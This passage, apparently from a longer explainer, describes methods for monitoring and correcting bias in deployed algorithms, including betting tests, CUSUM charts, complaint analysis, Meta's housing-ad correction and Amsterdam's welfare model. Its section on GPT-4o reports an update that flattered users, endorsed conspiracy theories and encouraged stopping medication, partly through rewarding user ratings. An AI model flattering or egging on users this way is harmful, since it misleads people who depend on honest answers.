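Each pair needs one applicant from each group, so the smaller group limits the number of pairs. If an employer gets 100 applications a week and 2% come from group Y, it gets two pairs a week. Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points would take about 36 weeks, and detecting one of 5 points would take more than 11 years. The employer could instead compare each applicant from Y with the average of many applicants from X, which removes most of the random variation in the results for X. At best, this cuts the number of Y applicants needed to detect a 20-point gap from 73 to about 36. Combining several jobs would supply more applicants, but totals across jobs can mislead.

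A year without an alarm is weak evidence that a tool treats a small group fairly. An auditor can work out beforehand the smallest gap the test could detect in a year. If that gap is 20 points, the auditor needs another method, such as sending the system matched applications that differ only in the applicant's group.

Large groups have the opposite problem, because a test of exact equality will eventually detect a gap too small to matter. Chugg and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, a true gap of 20 points takes nearly twice as long to detect, about as long as a gap of 15 points would take without a tolerance. A true gap of 6 points might take hundreds of times as long as a gap of 20 points would without a tolerance. The auditor has to choose the tolerance before the test begins, and that choice is partly a judgement about how much inequality is acceptable.

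### Changes after release

A fair system may become unfair later, which is known as fairness drift. The betting test can be slow to detect this if the gambler bets too heavily while the system is still fair. With a fixed bet of 40%, 100 pairs from a fair system would typically reduce the $1 to about one cent. If the selection rates then changed to 50% and 30%, reaching $20 would take about 179 more pairs, compared with 73 when starting from $1. Chugg and colleagues' rule mostly avoids this by keeping bets small while there is no sign of a gap. Their proof of eventual detection still requires the gap to last, so a short episode of bias could pass without an alarm.

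Another way to detect drift is a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up the amounts by which the gap exceeds an allowed level. In the standard version, the total can fall again but never below zero, so a long fair period does not offset later excesses. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, allows a gap of 11 percentage points between groups and raises an alert when the accumulated excess passes 10 points. If the gaps in four successive months are 12, 14, 15 and 17 points, the excesses are 1, 3, 4 and 6. The running total is 1, 4, 8 and then 14, so the alert comes in the fourth month.

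Narla contrasts the CUSUM chart with a monitor from Amazon that judges each period separately and alerts only when that period's margin of error lies outside the allowed range. A small excess that continues for a year might never trigger Amazon's monitor. But a CUSUM also adds up chance variation, which is larger when each month has few applicants, so the team has to work out how often its chosen alert level would give a false alarm. Narla tested the chart only on simulated changes.

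A third approach, runtime monitoring, updates an estimate of the gap after every decision. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* by Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) distinguishes two guarantees a monitor can offer. A pointwise guarantee means that the true value has, say, a 95% chance of falling within the reported range at any one moment. A uniform guarantee means a 95% chance that every range the monitor ever reports will contain the true value. Someone who watches continuously and acts on the most alarming reading needs the uniform guarantee, which makes the ranges wider. Unlike the gambler's stake, the estimate shows how large the gap is likely to be. This is useful because a range of 2 to 4 points calls for a different response than a range of 15 to 25 points, and a stake of $20 could come from either gap.

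Some changes in outcomes have little to do with bias. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) monitored models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will pay off early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, so the predictions are too low even if the models still rank borrowers correctly. Xu's test takes the number of early repayments each month as given and examines only which borrowers made them. In data from 2016 to 2025, a monitor of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018, but the main test showed no evidence that the link between scores and repayments had weakened beyond the allowed amount. Xu did not compare groups, but the distinction between overall level and ranking matters for audits that do. If early repayment rises from 1% to 2% in one group and from 2% to 4% in another, the gap doubles, even though the model may rank people in both groups as well as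 before.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee of few false alarms depends on assumptions about the data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) applied a related betting test to systems that forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic. The test raised an alarm in all 135 runs on data that nobody had tampered with, while the textbook guarantee would allow about 7. On artificial data with independent readings, the same software raised a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

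Han and Qu's test assumed that the readings could have arrived in any order, which is rarely true of traffic or the weather. The forecasting system also kept adjusting itself, which affected the readings. When they fed it artificial data with no drift, all 60 runs gave an alarm. The system reacted to the alarms by adapting faster, which greatly magnified one large forecasting error.

Chugg and colleagues' test needs a weaker assumption. It works through busy and quiet seasons as long as both groups have equal chances at each moment. It could still fail if the same people appear repeatedly. For example, pymetrics reused applicants' game results, so one poor performance could count as several losses for that person's group. Counting each person once would remove this problem. An auditor can also follow Han and Qu's advice to try a monitor on data that contains nothing to detect. For a fairness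 test, this could mean shuffling the group labels at random and counting how often the alarm still goes off.

### Outcomes that arrive late

A monitor can measure selection rates immediately, but it can measure error rates only once outcomes are known. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) ran a monitor on the COMPAS records from Broward County in date order, as if in real time. COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so the monitor could not count a high-risk label as a false positive until two years had passed. After that, it found a gap in error rates above its limit of 10 percentage points in less than a month.

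To prevent alarms based on the first few cases, the monitor began as though it had already seen 100 people in each group, half of them labelled high-risk:

estimated rate = (people labelled high-risk + 50) ÷ (people seen + 100).

If 8 of the first 10 people have a high-risk label, the estimate is 58 ÷ 110, or 53%, instead of 80%. If 800 of the first 1,000 do, it is 77%, because the invented cases matter less as real ones accumulate. This reduces early false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many there will be. In simulated university admissions, one choice of settings produced 1,031 alerts over 200,000 events for a method designed to accept women and men equally often. *FairMon* (2026) adds a graphical interface to this kind of monitor, so staff can set the rules and follow the rates on a chart.

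Baumeister and colleagues consider the two-year wait a minor drawback because courts use such tools for a long time. But that long use does not help the defendants scored during those two years. If the developer updates the tool every year, the outcomes will always come from a version that is no longer in use. Quicker outcomes, such as a missed court date, would shorten the wait, but they may relate differently to group membership.

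In medicine, outcomes are often known sooner. For *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used the design of a common risk calculator to build models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on records from US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and checked them every quarter until 2023, using 1.74 million operations in all.

The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but it lost more for Black patients. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three models. The researchers also tested versions that they recalibrated whenever predictions for the whole population deteriorated. Recalibration returned the sex gap to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and had no effect on it for pneumonia. It also did not close the new racial gap in the pneumonia model.

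A monitor should report each group's results as well as the gap between them. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration gap between women and men shrank, but only because its predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about the same. Updating the model improved calibration more for men, who had 91% of the operations, and left a wider gap than not updating. Someone who watched only the gap might therefore reject an update that made predictions better. Even with 1.74 million operations, the quarterly samples were too small to compare patients who were neither Black nor White.

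### Over-represented complaints

These monitors need the operator's decision records, which outsiders often can't get. A regulator or charity can instead collect complaints. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test whether a group's share of the complaints is too large for its share of the people who use the system or are subject to its decisions.

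Imagine that a fifth of a bank's 10,000 loan applicants belong to group G, and that 70 of the 200 complaints about refusals come from them. The group makes up 20% of applicants and 35% of complainants, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. By Bayes' rule, this factor equals the group's chance of reporting divided by the average chance. The chance of reporting is the chance of harm multiplied by the number of reports per case of harm, so

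over-representation = relative risk of harm × relative readiness to report.

If members of group G are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average applicant to report a harm they suffer, their relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, which means they suffer harm at least 40% more often than average.

With only 200 complaints, the true over-representation could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.1. Dai and colleagues therefore run a sequential test, in which a gambler bets that the next report will come from the group. The stake changes by a factor of

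1 + λ(r − βm),

where r is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, m is the group's share of users, and β is the over-representation that the auditor wants to rule out. Each group has its own stake. To correct for the number of groups, the stake has to reach the number of groups divided by the permitted error rate, which for 29 groups and a 10% error rate is 290 times its starting value.

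Over-representation is again easier to detect in larger groups. If a group with 20% of users makes 40% of the reports, a single test at the 5% level needs about 30 reports in total to show that the group is over-represented at all. If a group with 1% of users makes 2% of the reports, the test needs about 770, although both groups are over-represented by a factor of two.

### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

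Dai and colleagues tried the test on an existing reporting system outside AI. US patients, doctors and manufacturers report possible side effects of vaccines to a national database. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, the database received reports of heart inflammation. The betting test, applied to the reports in the order they arrived with an over-representation threshold of 2, would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk.

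The researchers knew which side effect to look for, although early case reports might have given a real investigator the same idea. The vaccine records are also probably more complete than complaints about an AI system would be, because medical staff and manufacturers must report some problems with vaccines.

No suitable mortgage complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them. They used 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants at three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They wanted to find cases where a lender refused an applicant whose debts were low relative to income. They simulated three reporting patterns: people with healthier finances were more likely to complain, every refused applicant complained, or people with weaker finances were more likely to complain. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test flagged a group and,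 in brackets, that group's true relative risk.

| Over-representation to exceed | Healthier finances, more complaints | Everyone refused complains | Weaker finances, more complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

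The flagged groups did have high rates of the harm, even when most complaints came from people with weak finances. However, alarms also came faster when the complaints were less helpful. A quicker, approximate version of the test did worse, and in one setting the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

The simulated applicants were also very willing to complain. If one refused applicant in 100 complained, 519 reports would require 51,900 refusals. A high refusal rate among people with low debts doesn't prove discrimination, because their credit scores or other recorded risks may differ.

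### Who reports, and who doesn't

The test depends on a limit to how readily each group reports, which can't be worked out from the reports alone. If a group faces twice the average risk but complains half as readily, it will make up its expected share of reports, and the test will miss the higher risk. People may not complain because they fear the consequences, have little time or expect nothing to change.

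Dai and colleagues reply that an auditor doesn't need to know the exact reporting rates, only how far a group's rate might exceed the average. The auditor can start with a low threshold and raise it without adding false alarms, to see how large a difference in reporting would be needed to explain the result. This protects better against exaggerated alarms than against missed ones. It may also be hard to guess how far a group's reporting rate could exceed the average. In the mortgage simulation where everyone who was refused complained, one group made 2.3 times as many reports per harm as average, because many of its refused applicants had high debts. With a difference that large, even an over-representation of 1.8 would be consistent with below-average risk.

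Many people also don't know that a system has harmed them. A rejected applicant, for example, rarely sees who was accepted. Dai and colleagues argue that this is a reason to collect reports, because people often can't tell whether their experience is part of a pattern until someone compares it with others. An applicant need only report the refusal, and an analyst can then look for discrimination. This doesn't help someone who never saw a job advertisement and so has nothing to report.

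False reports are a different problem, and Dai and colleagues include them in a second version of the model. Let h be the share of a group that suffers harm. Let t and f be the reporting rates of its harmed and unharmed members, both divided by the average reporting rate of all users. Then

over-representation = f + h(t − f).

If t is 2 and f is 1, an over-representation of 1.5 means that half the group has suffered harm. But if f is 1.5, the same over-representation could arise without any harm. The vaccine test used a threshold of 2, on the assumption that no group would make false reports at more than twice the average rate.

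An organised campaign could break such an assumption. If a group makes up 20% of users and files 20 of 100 reports, 40 extra reports from its members would raise its share of reports from 1 to about 2.1 times its share of users. The extra reports could still be true. For example, a union might encourage its members to report real problems that others ignore. Whether or not they are true, the reports no longer arrive independently, so an analyst should be cautious about a sudden burst of similar ones. Dai and colleagues leave open how people's incentives should affect the design of a reporting system. It is safer to treat an alarm as a reason to inspect the decision records than as a finding of bias.

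### Auditing by users

People already publish complaints about algorithms without any formal system. In what researchers call "everyday algorithm auditing", someone posts a suspicious result on social media, and others try the same thing and compare results. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes the strengths and limits of this practice. Users know their own culture, work and circumstances, so they notice faults that a developer may not have thought to test for. People used the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack in a similar way for decisions by human hosts, years before Airbnb published its own figures.

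Problems spread on social media when they make a striking post and affect many people. A fault that gives slightly worse answers to speakers of one dialect may do neither. Social media also don't show how many people had no problem. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum in which posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after May 2024. An observer could have noticed the increase at the time, but could not have told from the posts how common such use was or what caused the increase.

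Their proposal, aggregated individual reporting, would make this informal process a regular one. People affected by a specific system would report their experiences, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to agreed action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider. For example, a hospital might collect doctors' notes about software that writes up appointments. If errors cluster around medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and inform the vendor. A charity might collect complaints about a bank's loan algorithm, and the applicants' demographic details, to find out whether there is enough evidence for a legal case.

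Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, so they can't show how one system treats its users. Programmes that reward people for reporting flaws usually fix each flaw separately. Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism for mainstream AI that met all their conditions, although the EU's AI Act and a UN resolution call for ways to report harm.

Testing complaints for bias between groups requires knowing each reporter's group and the group make-up of the whole user population. The operator of a general chatbot may know neither. Without this information, an administrator could still find common faults by reading and sorting the complaints.

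### Flattery in GPT-4o

User feedback can both expose a fault and contribute to it, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025. On April 25, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users posted examples online, including answers that supported conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

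Dai and colleagues consider these complaints essential because OpenAI had not identified the problem before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists user feedback as one of several signals the company monitored after the launch, so the complaints clearly helped, but how much is uncertain.

The update also added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not measure how much the ratings alone contributed to the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

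OpenAI again relied on misleading feedback when it decided to release the update. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and the company's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' positive response. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer at the time, while many of the complaints were about what such answers might lead people to do.

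The flattery was a general fault rather than a disparity between groups. If it affected all users equally and they were equally ready to complain, each group would have made up its usual share of the reports, and a test for over-representation would not have detected the problem. Detecting it required comparing the number and content of complaints with those from before the update.

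## What happens when a system is corrected from its own records?

OpenAI dealt with the flattery in GPT-4o by restoring an earlier version. Most organisations that find a bias have no fairer version to go back to, so they have to change part of the system or the way people use it. The records that exposed the bias can help them decide what to change. But a corrected system produces different records, which can make it hard to tell whether the correction worked.

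### Where to intervene

| What to change | Evidence that points to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted quantity | People with equal scores differ on a second, more relevant record | The health score trained on spending, for which the manufacturer tested a mix of cost and illness |
| Training weights | Past decisions or investigations over-represent one group's failures | Amsterdam's welfare model, described below |
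| Cut-offs | The scores look sound, but selection or error rates differ at the current cut-off | A lender lowers the pass mark for one group |
| Ranking | Items that users want equally appear at different heights in a list | Friends' posts in Facebook's News Feed |
| Exposure | The people who see an item differ from those who could have seen it | Housing ads on Facebook, described below |
| Human procedure | The gap appears in what people do, not in the software's output | Airbnb hides guests' photos until the host accepts |

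Changing the cut-offs is often the easiest correction because it doesn't require access to the model. If 50% of group X and 30% of group Y score above a lender's cut-off of 60, the lender could lower the cut-off for group Y until 50% of that group pass too. The drawback is that two people with the same score may then get different decisions because of their group.

Narla tested a standard tool for adjusting cut-offs, using public data on lending, criminal justice, education and health care. When the groups' selection rates started more than 20 percentage points apart, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. When they started less than 5 points apart, it widened the gap in 3 of 4. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that a small gap in the data may be due to chance, and a cut-off chosen to remove it can create a real gap among new applicants.

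The five failures among the larger gaps disappeared when Narla either ignored very small groups or chose the cut-offs using separate data. The tool also picks at random between cut-offs for some people, so identical runs gave different results, and an applicant near the boundary could pass on one run and fail on the next, until Narla kept the random numbers the same.

### Housing ads on Facebook

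The best-documented correction of a live system was in advertising. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from their audience. Researchers later found that an ad could reach a skewed audience even if the advertiser excluded nobody.

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes several of these findings and their likely causes. Facebook delivered bodybuilding ads to an audience that was more than 80% male, probably because its software predicted that men would find them more relevant. Ads for science and engineering jobs also reached more men than women, but because other advertisers were competing harder for women's attention. That made women more expensive to reach, and software that looks for the cheapest views tends to choose men. A platform can therefore produce a disparity without predicting that women are less interested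 in the job.

The US housing department filed a complaint against Facebook in 2018, and the Justice Department sued its parent company, Meta, on June 21, 2022. The Justice Department alleged that Meta had intentionally classified users by characteristics such as race and sex, and that its algorithms affected groups differently. The two sides settled immediately. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing and paid $115,054, which the Justice Department's web page on the case describes as the legal maximum. The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, and the changes to its advertising system mattered more. Meta had to stop offering a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and build a system to make the audience that saw each housing ad more closely match the audience eligible to see it.

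### How Meta's correction works

Meta calls it the Variance Reduction System (VRS). "Variance" here means the distance between two audiences, not the usual statistical quantity. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For each group,

eligible ratio = all ads shown to the group's eligible members ÷ all ads shown to everyone eligible,

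delivery ratio = times this ad was shown to the group ÷ times this ad was shown to anyone.

The eligible ratio is based on the number of ads that eligible users saw rather than the number of eligible users. If 500 men and 500 women are eligible, and the men saw 60 ads each in the past month while the women saw 90, the eligible ratio is 40% men and 60% women. Meta would then aim for women to receive 60% of the ad's impressions (single displays of an ad to one user).

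The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

If the eligible ratios are 0.5 for men and 0.5 for women, and the delivery ratios are 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so 10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men for the two audiences to match. Meta calculates the variance separately for sex, which users report themselves, and for race, which it estimates with BISG from surnames and postal areas.

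Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how Meta closes the gap. Whenever a space for an ad comes up, the eligible ads compete in an automatic auction. The VRS changes a housing ad's chance of winning by multiplying part of its bid:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality bid.

The quality bid reflects how the ad affects the user's experience. A housing ad with an advertiser's bid of 4 and a quality bid of 2 has a total of 6 and would lose to a rival with a total of 7. Multiplying the advertiser's bid by 1.5 raises the housing ad's total to 8, so it wins.

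The program that decides whether to raise a bid gets a numerical summary of the user's activity and information about which groups have seen too little of the ad so far, but not the user's sex or race. During training, it was rewarded for raising bids that led to more impressions for those groups. Meta gave the program only totals for batches of impressions, with random noise added to protect privacy. But the program can work only if a person's activity is a fairly good guide to their sex and race, so leaving those details out of the inputs doesn't prevent it from using them indirectly.

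Separate versions of the program handle sex and race, and the system raises a bid only if both recommend it. In the more effective variant, it lowers the bid otherwise. Meta, where Timmaraju and colleagues worked, tested this variant for two weeks against an uncorrected comparison group. The share of ads with a variance above 10% fell by 76% for sex and 54% for estimated race. For example, if 20% of ads had been over that limit for each, about 5% would still have been over it for sex and 9% for race. Because the test had a comparison group, it is good evidence that the VRS reduces variance, but it does not show whether more people saw housing ads as a result.

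### What the reviewer checked

The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within 5% and 10% variance. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks the results every four months. Meta proposed and pays the firm, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice. The table shows ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

| | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
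| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

The 2023 figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the third report in the series. Some margins were narrow. When smaller ads with at least 300 impressions are included, 58.8% of ads were within 5% for estimated race, against a target of 56.8%. By the fifth report, this share had risen to 64.0%.

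Guidehouse recalculated every percentage from totals that Meta supplied and matched Meta's results exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. Guidehouse also created artificial data to test Meta's process and found that the results depended on the minimum BISG probability that Meta requires before assigning someone to a race. Guidehouse considered Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable. While investigating the test results, Meta found that a fault in its sampling software had made some samples of eligible users too small. In late 2023, about 10% of samples contained less than three quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse estimated the effect and concluded that Meta would have met its targets anyway.

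The agreement placed Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. On July 9, Meta's terms still required US advertisers to declare when their ads were for housing, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies. This is weak evidence that the VRS is still running, because Meta had already been treating housing ads separately since 2019 under an earlier settlement.

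### A test by outsiders

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, half to measure race and half to measure sex. In each pair, they declared one ad as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and left the other undeclared. Meta can reject a real housing ad that isn't declared, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and White men and women.

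All 18 of the ads used to measure race had a variance above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, and 15 of them fell below 5%. Sex needed less correction, since 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without the VRS.

The size of these improvements is less certain than it looks. Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of ads with the VRS switched on. If the system had consistently steered ads towards the wrong audience mix, those ads would still have appeared close to the target. The test does show that the VRS made different ads reach similar audiences, which is most of what it is supposed to do.

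Ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached was 12.0% higher. The two ads in each pair went to different sets of people so that they wouldn't compete with each other. Luck or rival advertisers could therefore explain the difference in any single pair. They are unlikely to explain an average over 36 pairs, but both figures could be different for campaigns that last longer than a day.

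Meta has voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, where it doesn't have to meet the settlement's targets. Imana and colleagues repeated the hair product test with the ad declared in each category. Black users made up about 60–65% of the audience without the VRS, 43–44% when the ad was declared as housing, and 55–60% when it was declared as a job or credit ad, so the correction was much weaker for jobs and credit. The comparison used only one type of ad, but the results were similar across three different audiences.

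### Counting impressions instead of people

The settlement measures impressions, so an ad can meet the target without reaching both groups equally. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. Each sex gets half the impressions, so if the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the variance is zero.

The targets also count every ad equally, regardless of how many people see it. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% of ads had 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does this, but readers could not rule it out from the published figures. Reporting results separately for small and large campaigns would solve the problem.

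A more basic objection is that a system can close a gap by levelling down, which means making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. These invented figures show two ways of correcting an ad.

| People who see the ad | No correction | Correction 1 | Correction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 190 | 290 |
| Group B | 200 | 190 | 250 |

Correction 1 removes the gap, but fewer people in each group see the ad. Correction 2 leaves a gap of 40 people, yet 60 more members of group B see the ad than under correction 1. An auditor who looked only at the gap would choose correction 1.

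Imana and colleagues found signs of levelling down in the hair product ad. In four of six pairs, both groups compared saw less of the ad when the VRS was on. In a fifth pair, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching rise in the other's. Six pairs of one ad are too few to show how common levelling down is.

Levelling down can help group B when the thing advertised is limited. Only one household can rent a particular flat, however many people see the ad. Under correction 1, group B makes up half of the people who see it, compared with 40% before, so its members as a whole have a better chance of getting the flat. The landlord loses some potential tenants, but the number of homes stays the same. With a training course that has empty places, or a benefit that anyone eligible can claim, each person who misses the ad may lose something and nobody gains from it.

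### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler correction. They divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the large majority of comparisons for every group, the four campaigns reached more people than one $20 campaign with the VRS, and at a lower cost per person. The higher cost of the VRS is therefore partly due to how Meta designed it. The researchers did not compare split budgets with an ordinary uncorrected campaign, so the result doesn't show that splitting a budget adds no cost.

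Advertisers in the United States can't do this for housing, because platforms don't let them target housing ads by sex or race. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could do it for them, since it already estimates both.

Corpus and Koenecke tried a similar approach in a real campaign by a US state agency, which was using Google ads to promote a website for small business owners and wanted to reach women and men equally. The agency ran two campaigns, one set to maximise clicks and the other to maximise the number of people who used the website. Google labels users as male, female or unknown. Targeting only men and women would exclude people Google knows little about, who may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. Advertisers can't target the unknown group alone, so the researchers alternated between adding it to the campaign for men and to the campaign for women.

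| Men's share of impressions among users with a known label | Original campaign | Split budget, known users only | Split budget, unknown users added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Campaign for use of the website | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

For known users, the split helped in the first campaign but produced a larger gap in the opposite direction in the second. The likely reason is that prices differ between men and women. If 1,000 impressions cost $50 when shown to men and $55 when shown to women, spending $50 on each group buys 1,000 impressions for men and 909 for women, so men get 52% of them. An advertiser would need to keep adjusting the budgets as prices change.

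Adding unknown users made the campaign cheaper than targeting men and women separately, though still more expensive than no targeting at all. In the first campaign, it changed men's share by only 0.3 points, which is well within the margin of error. The original campaigns ran from April to November 2024 and the split ones in January and February 2025, so some of the differences in the table may be due to the time of year. Running both versions at once would have been a better test.

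### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The housing ads show that a correction can succeed by its own measure and still have unwanted effects. In Amsterdam, a correction that seemed to work in tests failed when the city used it on real applications.

Smart Check was a model that flagged welfare applications in Amsterdam for further investigation. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, drawing partly on the city's own documents. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while catching more errors and fraud. It trained the model on past investigations and left out nationality, gender and age, but tests showed that the model would wrongly flag people with a migration background, and people without Dutch nationality, more often than others.

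The city responded by reweighting the training data. The standard version of this method gives each record the weight

(size of group × number with that result) ÷ (all records × number in the group with that result).

For example, 1,000 past investigations might include 400 people with a migration background and 600 without. Investigators found a problem in 120 of the 400 cases (30%) and 80 of the 600 (13%). Each problem found in the first group gets a weight of 400 × 200 ÷ (1,000 × 120), or 0.67, and each in the second gets 1.5. Records without a problem get a weight of 1.14 in the first group and 0.92 in the second. With these weights, both groups have a problem rate of 20%, so the model no longer learns that one group is riskier.

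After reweighting, the difference in wrongful flags largely disappeared in tests. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and the city abandoned the project.

Reweighting could cause a reversal like this. If investigators had recorded more problems in the first group only because they looked harder, equal rates would be closer to the truth. But if part of the difference was real, equal rates would make the model overestimate the risk in the other group and wrongly flag more of its members. The training data can't show which is the case, because they contain results only for people the city investigated.

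Other explanations are possible. New applicants may differ from the people the city investigated in the past, and the pilot was small enough that chance could have affected the results. The difference between women and men also shows the risk of correcting for one characteristic and assuming that the others will stay balanced. Running a pilot was useful because it revealed the problem before the city had used the model widely.

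### Patrols and crime records

If Amsterdam had kept Smart Check, later versions would have learned from the investigations earlier ones had triggered. A group that the model flagged too often would have appeared in more of the records. This is a feedback loop, and the best-known example is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to direct patrols.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. A police force has ten patrols, and each records two incidents a day in whichever district it visits. For historical reasons, the records start with 60 incidents in North and 40 in South. The table shows the records ten days later under three rules.

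| How the force uses the records | North | South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends every patrol to the district with more incidents | 260 | 40 | 87% |
| Divides patrols in proportion to incidents | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| Divides patrols in proportion, but discounts incidents by patrol rate | 109 | 89 | 55% |

Under the first rule, South never gets another patrol, and it looks safe only because crime there isn't recorded. The second rule preserves the original imbalance, although it seems more reasonable. North gets six patrols and records 12 new incidents a day, while South gets four and records 8, so the new data seem to confirm that North has 60% of the crime. The force could continue for years without discovering that the districts have equal amounts of crime.

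In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) proved that the second rule can produce a worse result than this. If North really had slightly more crime, its share of the patrols would keep growing until it had nearly all of them, far more than the difference in crime justifies.

They correct this by discounting the incidents that patrols discover, more heavily where a patrol was more likely to be. On the first day, North gets 60% of the patrols, so the software keeps 40% of its new incidents, or 4.8 of 12. South gets 40% of the patrols, so the software keeps 60% of its new incidents, which is also 4.8 of 8. Both districts now add the same number to the records each day, so the original difference of 20 incidents matters less and less. After 100 days, North's share would be about 51%.

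This repair works like reweighting clicks by the chance that a user saw an item, and it has the same weakness. If a district gets no patrols, it has no new incidents to adjust. The repair also assumes that a patrol is equally likely to record a given crime in either district. If officers stop and search more people in North, they will find more crime there per patrol, and the discount will not remove the difference. Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols in the same way, so the force should not discount them. Ensign and colleagues found that including these reports weakens the feedback loop but can't eliminate it without the repair. Residents may also be more willing to report crimes in some districts than in others, just as some people are more willing to complain about AI systems.

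A correction can also start its own feedback loop. If a bank lowers its cut-off for one group and then retrains its model on the results, the new data will contain more of that group's riskier borrowers. The model could then underrate the whole group, as in the earlier example of a manager who held one group to a lower hiring standard. The bank can guard against this by comparing people with similar scores before and after the change, and by recording which cut-off applied to each loan.

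### Testing a correction

A before-and-after comparison can make a useless correction look effective. Suppose an employer uses 100 screening tools, none of them biased, and tests each one for bias with a 5% false-positive rate. About five will fail by chance. If the employer makes changes to those five that have no effect and tests them again a year later, all five will probably pass. The employer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the changes worked.

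A comparison group prevents this mistake. The employer could adjust some of the tools that failed, chosen at random, and leave the rest alone for a few months. If both sets improve equally, the adjustments made no difference. Leaving a tool unchanged is harder to justify when there is strong evidence that it harms people. One compromise is to correct every tool but in random order, so that the tools not yet corrected serve as the comparison.

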